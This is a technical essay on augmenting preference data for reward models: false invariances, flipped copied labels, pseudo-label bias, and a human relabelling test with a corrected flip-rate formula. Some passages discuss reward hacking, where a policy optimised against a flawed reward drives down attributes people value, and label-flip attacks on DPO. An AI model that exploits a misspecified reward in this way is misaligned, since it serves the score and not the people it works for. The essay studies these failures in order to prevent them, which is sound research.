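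Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, extend the result to numerical outputs and to versions that are not equally likely. An invariant model must give every version in a group the same score. The best such score is the group's average, so the mean squared error is at least the variance of the true scores within the group. If an answer's true score is 2.0, its paraphrase's is 1.4, and both are equally common, an invariant reward model has a mean squared error of at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on them. For preferences, if 30% of a pair's altered versions have a different winner from the rest, an invariant model picks the wrong winner in at least 30% of the versions. More data or a larger network cannot lower these bounds.

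Wang and colleagues tested the theoretical accuracy limit on printed digits, using a network designed to ignore quarter turns and reflections. Because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, the limit for those two digits is 50%. The network classified 63% of the 6s and 76% of the 9s correctly, compared with 95% and 96% for an ordinary network. It probably exceeded the limit because a rotated 9 doesn't exactly match a 6 in every font. On most other digits it was about as accurate as the ordinary network, and on 8s it was more accurate.

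They also trained a robot on a mixture of two tasks. One was to stack a triangle on a cube, where mirroring the scene does no harm. The other was to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, where a policy that treats mirrored scenes alike can do no better than chance. If a fraction $c$ of the tasks were stacking, the predicted maximum success rate was $0.5 + 0.5c$, and the robot's results closely matched this prediction.

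A penalty with a large but finite $\lambda$ approaches the same limit. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 6s from 9s, using upside-down copies with the labels swapped, and tested it on digits rotated 45 degrees. Penalizing differences between the outputs for a digit and its upside-down copy never clearly beat training without augmentation, and accuracy fell as the penalty grew.

A false invariance can hurt a model even when the altered inputs never occur in real data, as Wang and colleagues show with a variant of the pushing task. Different shades of grey marked the left and right sides, so no real scene was the mirror image of another and no two had conflicting labels. The mirror-blind network still succeeded only 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary one. It could not use the easiest clue, which side was which, and had to learn the shades instead. A reward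 model trained on scrambled copies to ignore word order could have the same trouble with ordinary sentences, even if no user would ever write the copies or have preferences about them.

### Copied labels that are wrong at random

For label copying, start with the mildest case. Suppose a fraction $P$ of raters would prefer the first answer in an altered pair, and the copied label reverses the verdict at a random rate $\varepsilon$, regardless of content. The label favours the first answer with probability

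$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

A reward model trained on enough of these labels learns this probability instead of $P$. If $P = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it learns 0.82. As with the shortened answers earlier, the model still ranks the answers correctly as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

When 10% of labels are flipped, strong preferences shrink the most. In Bradley–Terry scores, the gap for a 69% preference falls from 0.8 to 0.63, and the gap for a 90% preference falls from 2.2 to 1.5. A 99.9% preference falls from 6.9 to 2.2, and no preference can produce a larger gap than that. Very bad answers therefore look less bad than they are. Suppose raters compare every answer with a standard one that has a score of 0. Nine times out of ten, a risky policy writes an answer that 65% of raters prefer to the standard one. The rest of the time,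 it writes an answer that only 0.1% prefer. The policy's true average score is −0.13, so the standard answer is better, but its learned average is +0.22.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites research from 2025 in which Bradley–Terry reward models got worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong. If the flips really are random and the trainer knows their rate, there is a correction. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) states it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

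$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss on the true labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the given label has a weight of 1.125 and the reversed label has a weight of −0.125. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, both weights become very large in magnitude, and so does the noise. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that the trainer knows the flip rate, but in practice tunes it by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out data.

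### Copied labels that are wrong for a reason

Augmentations rarely flip labels at random. In the earlier example of a robot that presses a button on its last step, 10 of the 11 possible 50-step crops reversed the scripted teacher's preference. Suppose that one pair in ten depends on a late event, and that cropping flips 10 in 11 of those pairs and none of the others. The overall flip rate is only 9%, but for the pairs with late events $\varepsilon$ is 0.91, so a true preference of 90% looks like 17%, and the model learns the opposite of what people want. The flip rate has to be below one half for each *kind* of pair that the model can tell apart. The corrected loss would not help here, because it would apply a 9% rate to every pair.

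Wrong labels can also move reward to features that nobody values. Suppose a program rewrites every answer in the same flat tone. The copies still differ in correctness and length but no longer in courtesy, yet they keep ratings that include credit for the courtesy of the originals. If length correlated at 0.6 with courtesy in the originals and not at all with correctness, it is the only remaining feature that predicts this credit. A linear model trained on the copies then gives length a weight of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, although the raters did not care about length.

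Flips that depend on content are powerful because their effects add up. In a linear reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, flipping one label shifts the gradient by exactly the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current weights are. If an augmentation always flips pairs in which the winner was more courteous, every flip pushes the weight on courtesy down. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the same property of DPO to defend against attackers who choose which labels to flip to steer a model towards a particular policy. Their defence removes or downweights the $K$ pairs with the largest impact. An augmentation isn't designed to steer the model, but its flips may follow a pattern just as consistently. Using the defence on augmented data would also discard informative pairs, since a correct label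 on an unusual pair can have a large impact too.

### Confident pseudo-labels repeat the mistake

Pseudo-labels can turn a bias in the reward model into new training data. For example, the model that gives correctness a weight of 1.3 and courtesy no weight might label two answers that raters haven't judged. One is correct but rude, with features (2, −2). The other is of average correctness and very courteous, with features (0, 2.5). Their true scores are 1.0 and 1.25, so raters would slightly prefer the courteous answer. The model scores them 2.6 and 0, so it is 93% confident that the rude one is better.

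If the confidence threshold is 90%, this pair passes and the rude answer is labeled the winner. The label records the win as certain, so the next round of training pushes the model's confidence above 93%. Pairs the model is still unsure about, where the courtesy ratings might have had some influence, do not pass the threshold. When the errors are random flips, the same process can be useful, because a model that ranks the answers correctly produces cleaner labels than the ones it learned from.

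Kang, He and colleagues (2023) describe a related problem, the *similarity trap*, in *STRAPPER*. Two clips of a car may be nearly identical, except that in one the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. People would prefer a third clip, of crooked but safe driving, to the unsafe clip but not to the other one. A consistency penalty pulls the model's judgments of the two similar clips together. A half-trained model may also label them a tie, and the next model then learns to overlook the pedestrian.

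Kang and colleagues added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE, the algorithm that SURF builds on. One used only pseudo-labels, and the other three also enforced consistency between copies whose state numbers differed by up to half a per cent. All four helped on two walking tasks, where the three consistency methods matched or beat pseudo-labels alone. But the consistency methods did poorly on robot manipulation tasks, such as opening a window. Kang and colleagues explain that manipulation needs precision, so tiny differences can decide success.

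This fits the theory, but they did not check how often the half-per-cent changes altered the scripted teacher's preference, so something else may have caused the failure. To fix it, they added a training term that discourages the model from giving randomly matched pairs the same label, which makes its predictions more confident. The term improved performance on manipulation but reduced it on walking. More confident predictions would not fix the courtesy example, where the model is already confident and wrong.

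### What a policy does with the error

A small bias in a reward model can cause a large change in behaviour, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores best. Suppose answers have a word limit, so each extra unit of courtesy displaces 0.4 units of correctness. Under the true weights, adding a unit of courtesy raises the score by $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. With the learned courtesy weight of 0.25, it lowers the score by 0.15. Reinforcement learning therefore removes courtesy for as long as this trade-off stays the same, even though the learned weight on courtesy is still positive.

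*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that optimising a reward that leaves out some attributes entirely drives those attributes to their lowest possible values, if attributes compete for limited resources and the optimisation settles on a final state. A very large $\lambda$ risks this outcome.

An incomplete reward is not always exploitable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse set of rooms strictly above a better one. Shrinking the weights unevenly can also be harmless. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is unsafe, because the robot would clean the attic and the bedroom (worth 2.5 together) rather than the kitchen alone.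 Similarly, halving the weight on courtesy matters only if the policy can produce two answers that the halved weight would rank in the wrong order.

How soon the harm appears depends on whether the overrated outputs are common or rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this for a policy with a handful of possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 before optimisation. One flawed reward overrates two bad outputs that are rare at first. Optimising it raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as the optimisation gets stronger. If outputs are instead selected by their score, the true reward reaches 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. Another flawed reward overrates an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers the true reward from the start.

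An invariance that fails only for rare answers, such as those with a tenfold dosing error, would probably follow the first pattern. Early results would look good, and the trainer might conclude that the augmentation was safe.

### Excessive invariance

Research on image classifiers shows most clearly that training for consistency can make a model ignore what people see. An attacker can often fool an ordinary classifier with changes to an image that people barely notice. To prevent this, developers train *robust* classifiers, whose output should stay the same under any change below a certain size. This is a consistency requirement that uses the worst possible alteration instead of a random one.

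Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues pointed out the opposite failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Their classifiers were often too invariant, so an image's content could change completely while the predicted probabilities for all 1,000 classes stayed identical. These classifiers had not been trained for robustness. The usual loss rewards correct predictions, which may require only a few predictive features, so training doesn't encourage a network to use the rest. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), they note that a classifier that gives every image the same label would be perfectly robust.

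*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that robust training makes the problem worse. It studied images of handwritten digits, where each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. One classifier came with a proof that it would keep the correct label for 87% of test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. The proof is valid, but it assumes that these changes never alter the correct label.

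Tramèr and colleagues made changes within this limit that turned one digit into another. A program altered 100 images by moving each towards a similar image of a different digit, and one researcher altered 50 by hand. Forty people labelled samples of the altered images. The classifier agreed with people on only about 60% of the automatic images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and 12% of the handmade ones.

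The difference between these figures mostly reflects how often the alteration worked. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the 100 automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier gave the original label to 96% of the automatic images, so it seems to have missed nearly every real change. On automatic images that people read as a new digit, an undefended network matched their label 51% of the time, and five robust networks matched it between 8% and 27% of the time.

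Networks trained to ignore changes of up to 0.2 were also worse than an undefended network at noticing changes of 0.3 and more, so the invariance extended beyond the range used in training. A reward model that learns to ignore single-word edits might likewise ignore longer ones. Augmenting the training data with random rotations and shifts, which don't change which digit an image shows, made the robust networks agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network did. A true invariance can therefore reduce reliance on the wrong features.

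The test images did not reveal the problem because the number of bright pixels in them helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and small changes hardly affect that number. A network can therefore rely on it and still score well. Similarly, in the courtesy example with correlated features, the model that ignores courtesy orders about 90% of random pairs correctly, because correct answers are usually courteous too.

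### Could a better similarity check prevent this?

One response to a false invariance is to enforce consistency only between items that are similar in the relevant way, which requires a measure of that similarity. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, and they prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

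1. Suppose you have an aligned distance. Keep one labelled example of each class, and give every new image the label of the nearest example. The nearest one is always of the right class, so you have a perfect classifier.
2. Suppose instead that you have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

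Suppose a program could determine, for any two answers, whether a rater would give them the same score. With one example answer for each possible score, it could score any new answer by finding the example that matches, and nobody would need a reward model. Cosine similarity and asking a language model whether two texts mean the same thing are both imperfect substitutes for such a program.

The proof rules out only a measure that is perfect for all inputs. A trainer needs much less, such as confidence that a few specific alterations don't change a particular kind of judgment. Tramèr and colleagues themselves built their program on the assumption that slightly rotating or shifting a digit does not change what it is, and they checked this assumption with people.

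### Regulariser or misspecification?

A consistency penalty acts as a regulariser when its influence shrinks as human ratings accumulate. The ratings can then correct the errors it introduces, which are largest when the model would have been unreliable anyway. If the penalty's weight $\lambda$ stays fixed or goes to infinity as the number of ratings grows, the penalty becomes a misspecification, because the ratings can no longer correct what it assumes about people.

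We can find how strong the claim is by reversing the formula for the best $\lambda$. For a single feature, $(w^*)^2 d^2$ is the mean squared change that the augmentation makes to the true score, and the penalty is right when this equals $\sigma^2 / (N\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$, 1,000 ratings and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.0001, so anyone who trains with these values is in effect claiming that a typical paraphrase moves the true score by about 0.01. This may be reasonable for a program that swaps "begin" and "start". In the courtesy example, the typical change was 16 times larger.

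Choosing $\lambda$ on held-out data helps only if that data can expose the mistake. A test set with copied labels will make a large $\lambda$ score well, because it contains the same false assumption. Fresh ratings of original answers are better, but they measure average error on ordinary answers, and a policy may later produce unusual ones.

More varied training data can also protect a feature. In the one-feature formula, the weight depends on $\lambda d^2$ relative to $s^2$, the variance of the feature in the rated answers. If the variance of courtesy were 4 instead of 1, the learned weight would be 0.4 instead of 0.25. The pairs in which Srivastava and colleagues make an answer better or worse on one attribute have a similar effect, because they teach the reward model to respond to that attribute. These pairs protect only the attributes that the program edits, so they would protect courtesy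 only if it were one of them.

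## Testing an augmentation against human judgments

A trainer can find out whether an augmentation reverses preferences by showing people the same pairs with and without it. But people also change their minds about unaltered pairs, so a fair test has to measure how often that happens and correct for it.

### The relabelling test

1. Sample pairs from the data that the program will alter, with enough of each type of content to analyse separately.
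2. Ask raters to judge the original pairs.
3. Alter half of the pairs exactly as in training. If the program will paraphrase the two answers separately, the test has to do the same.
4. A few days later, show each rater the pairs they judged before, half of them altered and half unchanged.
5. Hide which pairs the program altered, and randomise which answer appears on the left.
6. Count how often the second verdict differs from the first. Call this share $d$ for the altered pairs and $d_0$ for the unchanged ones.

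In step 4, raters should not see any earlier verdict. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers. On 200 occasions, the next page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some explained why it was better. Raters who know the original label could defend it just as readily. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (2024), the researchers took this risk when they checked augmented texts themselves with the original text and its label on the screen. *DramaGrow* (2026), which tests language models as judges of serial dramas, used a safer design in which five raters judged 66 ordinary pairs and 30 deliberately altered ones without knowing which were which.

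The same person has to judge both the original pair and the altered one. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. At that rate, if a trainer gave altered pairs to new raters and compared their judgments with the old labels, even a harmless alteration would seem to reverse about 44% of preferences.

The delay also has to be the same for altered and unchanged pairs. Raters may recognise an unchanged pair and repeat their verdict from memory, which lowers $d_0$ and makes the alteration look worse than it is. A longer delay reduces this effect, but raters' standards can drift in the meantime. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some images again after six months. The new ratings agreed only moderately with the old ones (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect), apparently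 because the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in what the images represented.

### How often raters disagree with themselves

The most direct recent estimate of $d_0$ comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). People compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information, and ten of them returned after three days to judge 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The share was 73.9% when they had first called that answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This puts $d_0$ at about 0.32, with a margin of error of 0.11. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

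Ratings of single answers are unstable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings that the same person gave to near-identical exchanges in PRISM. In 19.9% of 683 comparisons, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Judging how similar two answers are seems less a matter of taste, but in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), only 16 of 24 repeat judgments produced the same rating on a five-point scale.

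### From disagreement to a flip rate

Suppose that a rater has a settled preference about each pair, and that each verdict departs from it with the same small probability $e$, independently of the others. Two verdicts on an unchanged pair differ if exactly one of them is a slip, so $d_0 = 2e(1-e)$. If an alteration leaves the preference alone, the verdicts before and after it also differ with probability $d_0$. If it reverses the preference, the verdicts differ unless exactly one is a slip, which gives $1-d_0$. When the alteration reverses a share $f$ of preferences,

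$$d = (1-f)\,d_0 + f\,(1-d_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{d-d_0}{1-2d_0}$$

This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978), which uses the results of an imperfect test to estimate how common something is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general version, in which the test can have different error rates for positive and negative cases.

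If raters change 20% of their verdicts on repeats and 25% after the alteration, the flip rate is $0.05/0.60$, or about 8%. A trainer who skipped the repeats would estimate it at 25%.

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes equally often on original and altered pairs. An alteration that only makes the choice harder breaks this assumption. In the earlier typing-error example, the better answer stays better, but the chance that a rater picks it falls from 69% to 52%. If each judgment is made independently with those probabilities, $d_0$ is 0.43 and $d$ is 0.49, and the formula gives a flip rate of 43% even though no ranking has reversed. The figure is useful for label copying because it is the rate of random label flips that would weaken the preference by the same amount. To tell weakening from reversal, the trainer can ask several raters about the same altered pair and see which answer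 the majority prefers.

The formula also assumes that pairs on which raters are noisy are no more likely to flip than other pairs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists constant error rates as a limitation when it applies the same correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments. In preference data the assumption is probably false, since close pairs are both the noisiest and the easiest to flip. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with no disagreement in either condition, and the other half are close, with $d_0 = 0.40$ and $d = 0.50$. The averages are still 0.20 and 0.25, but half of the close pairs have flipped, so the true flip rate is 25%, not the 8% that the formula gives.

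### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the trainer uses different pairs for the two conditions, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 0.20 and 0.25 at the 5% significance level. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of pairs per condition:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[d_0(1-d_0)+d(1-d)\big]}{(d-d_0)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.3475}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}090$$

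Each pair needs two judgments, so the test takes about 4,360 in total. These would take four to six hours at the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' raters spent on each pair of clips, or over 360 hours at the five minutes per pair that *DramaGrow*'s raters averaged.

A trainer can save effort by having the same rater judge each pair three times, twice in its original form and once altered. Under the error model above, this design needs about 780 pairs, or 2,340 judgments.

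Noisy raters make the test much more expensive, as the table shows.

| Disagreement on repeats | Flip rate if alteration adds 5 points | Pairs per condition to detect an 8.3% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6% | 400 |
| 0.20 | 8% | 1,090 |
| 0.32 | 14% | 3,900 |
| 0.41 | 28% | 17,000 |

The last two rows correspond to all the repeated pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and to the pairs with only a slight preference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this kind of correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens here as $d_0$ approaches one half.

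Training raters to apply a fixed standard might reduce the noise, but it could also change what they prefer. Dropping inconsistent raters could also change the preferences being measured. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

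A statistically insignificant result does not prove that the alteration is safe. If disagreement were 20% in both conditions, with 1,090 pairs in each, the flip rate could still be as high as 5.6%.

### Why the average is not enough

An augmentation could have a flip rate of 8.3% if it never changed the preference in five sixths of the pairs and reversed it in half of the rest. If that remaining sixth consists of condolence messages, the labels copied to them are no more accurate than random guesses. If the flips are concentrated in an even smaller group, as with the late events in the earlier cropping example, most of the copied labels for that group are wrong.

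The trainer should also measure $d_0$ separately for each type. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical exchanges very differently. They judged that in 57% of them the person had no plausible basis for a preference, as with the greetings. In another 32%, the person could reasonably have applied different standards, as with a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model. Subtracting an average $d_0$ would overstate the flip rate for such content and understate it for content that people judge consistently.

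Checking each type separately for serious harm takes relatively few judgments. If raters change 20% of their verdicts when they judge the same pair again, about 36 pairs per condition are enough to detect a type in which half of the preferences flip. A trainer can therefore screen many types and then collect more judgments on the suspicious ones. Testing many types will produce some false alarms, so the follow-up should use new pairs.

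### The baseline of ordinary paraphrasing

The same baseline problem arises when researchers test language models instead of people. In *counterfactual prompting*, they change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the output to that detail. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a harmless paraphrase changed the output just as often.

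On 919 medical questions, swapping the patient's gender changed a small model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence, which altered a similar share of the text, changed the answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not significant. A larger model changed its answer slightly more often after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the paraphrase (6.0%).

They then revisited a study that had found medical advice from language models to be sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They tested four alterations on three questions about treatment, using two models and five measures of change. Only 5 of the 120 comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline, all for one model and the alteration that added expressive language. Repeating the same prompt was not a strict enough control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of alteration, question and model, the answers varied more than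 repeating the prompt could explain, but 12 of these effects were no larger than those of paraphrasing.

Real effects can remain after comparison with paraphrases. When a biography was changed from male to female, the log-odds that a model would call its subject a professor rather than a nurse fell by about 0.5. The larger of the two models tested changed its final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often after this edit than after a paraphrase, so the flip rate alone would have suggested almost no bias.

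A change in a reward model's score after an edit is therefore weak evidence about the feature that the edit targeted. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the errors, and the reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which looked like a penalty for opening vowels. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites cancels the side effects, provided that GPT-4o makes the same incidental changes in both directions and that their effects on the score are additive. With this method, the apparent preference of several leading reward models for longer answers shrank considerably.

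When testing an augmentation on people, though, the trainer should subtract only the reversals found in repeat judgments of the same answers. If making answers more formal reverses 10% of preferences and ordinary paraphrasing also reverses 10%, formality is not especially harmful, but 10% of the copied labels are still wrong. The paraphrase baseline helps find the cause, since it suggests that making the rewrites less formal would not help. The test should also use the program's single rewrites, with all their side effects, because the reward model will train on them.

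### Cheaper substitutes

**Embedding similarity** can miss important differences between texts. Ghafouri and colleagues selected pairs of prompts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the threshold Wu and colleagues used for some of their altered texts. Only three of the seven selected pairs had the same meaning. In the other four, one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other.

Even for the three equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to wording, but nobody in that dataset rated the same prompt twice, so some of the difference may be ordinary inconsistency.

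Language-model judges may not share people's preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model predicted users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised answers much more often than users did. A judge with this bias could approve an augmentation that adds personal details. Language-model judges are also inconsistent, so their judgments need to be repeated too. Across three runs on one benchmark, *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured self-agreement of 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. The usual standard for good agreement is 0.8.

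*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample, measuring the judge's errors on it, and correcting for them with the Rogan–Gladen method. This works if the judge can detect what people detect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looks for wrong labels in image datasets. In one dataset, judges flagged only 1 of the 14 labels that a person considered wrong. After correction, an estimated 43% of that dataset's labels were wrong, with a confidence interval from 16% to 70%.

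**The reward model's own agreement** is circular evidence that an augmentation preserves human preferences. Score tying trains the model to give an item and its augmented copy the same score, so agreement shows only that the training worked. Testing a reward model trained without the augmentation removes this circularity, but a model that cannot detect a tenfold overdose will still score an answer the same after an edit introduces one.

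Downstream performance is not sensitive enough to detect wrong labels reliably. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Wu found that swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a flip rate of 8% could easily go unnoticed. The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

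Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. A reward model trained with half the labels swapped chose no better than chance, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the swapped-label model's own scores for its chosen answers still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a trainer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

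The relabelling test will miss the overdose too if raters do, so it does not replace the factual check on numbers, names and negations.

### What to do with the result

The best remedy depends on which kind of invariance failed. Alongside the relabelling test, the trainer can ask raters to compare each answer with its altered copy. If the raters show no preference and the flip rate is low for every type of content, even tying the two scores is reasonable.

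If raters prefer the originals but the flip rate is low, the trainer should **tie the rankings and not the scores**. Label copying does this. A stricter alternative is to penalise changes in the gap between the two answers:

$$\lambda\Big[\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)-\big(r(T(A))-r(T(B))\big)\Big]^2$$

Some evidence suggests that rankings are more reliable to preserve than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators compared 612 pairs of images and also rated the images separately. They agreed more in their direct comparisons than in the orders implied by their ratings (a kappa of 0.373 against 0.306). But the images were unaltered, so this supports the remedy only indirectly.

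If the flips are concentrated in certain edits or types of content, the trainer can narrow the alteration. Yang, Levy and colleagues found that a small model's answer about whether patients could manage at home flipped 6% of the time when paraphrases changed 5% of the prompt's text, and 14% of the time when they changed 60%. People may not react the same way, so the trainer should retest the narrower version. The retest should use new pairs, because some types of content will have passed the first time by luck.

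**Lowering $\lambda$** makes sense when the shifts are small and labels are scarce. If raters choose the original over its paraphrase 60% of the time, whatever the answer, paraphrasing lowers the score by 0.4. With 100 ratings and a noise variance of 1, the earlier one-feature formula then gives a best $\lambda$ of about 0.06. Yang and colleagues' image classifier was more accurate at $\lambda = 5$ than at 20, so a smaller penalty can help in practice. Label copying has no $\lambda$, but the trainer can give the altered pairs less weight instead.

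If an augmentation flips preferences predictably, the trainer can change the label to match. But correct labels may not be enough. In Huang and colleagues' test on rotated 6s and 9s, adding relabelled upside-down copies made the classifier worse at recognising tilted digits. Only their penalty on differences in loss beat training without augmentation. The square roots in its formula keep the penalty weak early in training, when losses are large. A version without the square roots never beat training without augmentation, and at high $\lambda$ it did no better than guessing. Where no rule gives the new label, the trainer can use the verdicts that raters gave on altered pairs in the human-judgment test.

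A trainer could also use a learned augmentation instead of choosing one by hand. In *Learning Multimodal Data Augmentation in Feature Space*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained one network to alter the internal features of another, which classified combinations of images, text and tables. They trained the first network to make the examples harder to classify, and used a consistency penalty to keep the classifier's predictions close to those for the originals. On a dataset of hateful memes, accuracy was 69.4% without augmentation, 74.3% with augmentation but no consistency penalty, and 75.6% with both, so most of the gain came from the harder examples.

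This consistency check is circular in the same way as relying on a reward model's own agreement. It keeps altered examples on the same side of the classifier's decision boundary, but people might draw that boundary elsewhere. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk somewhat by applying the penalty only when the classifier was fairly confident. To adapt the method to preferences, a trainer could have people judge a sample of the learned alterations periodically during training and discard the kinds that reverse their judgments.
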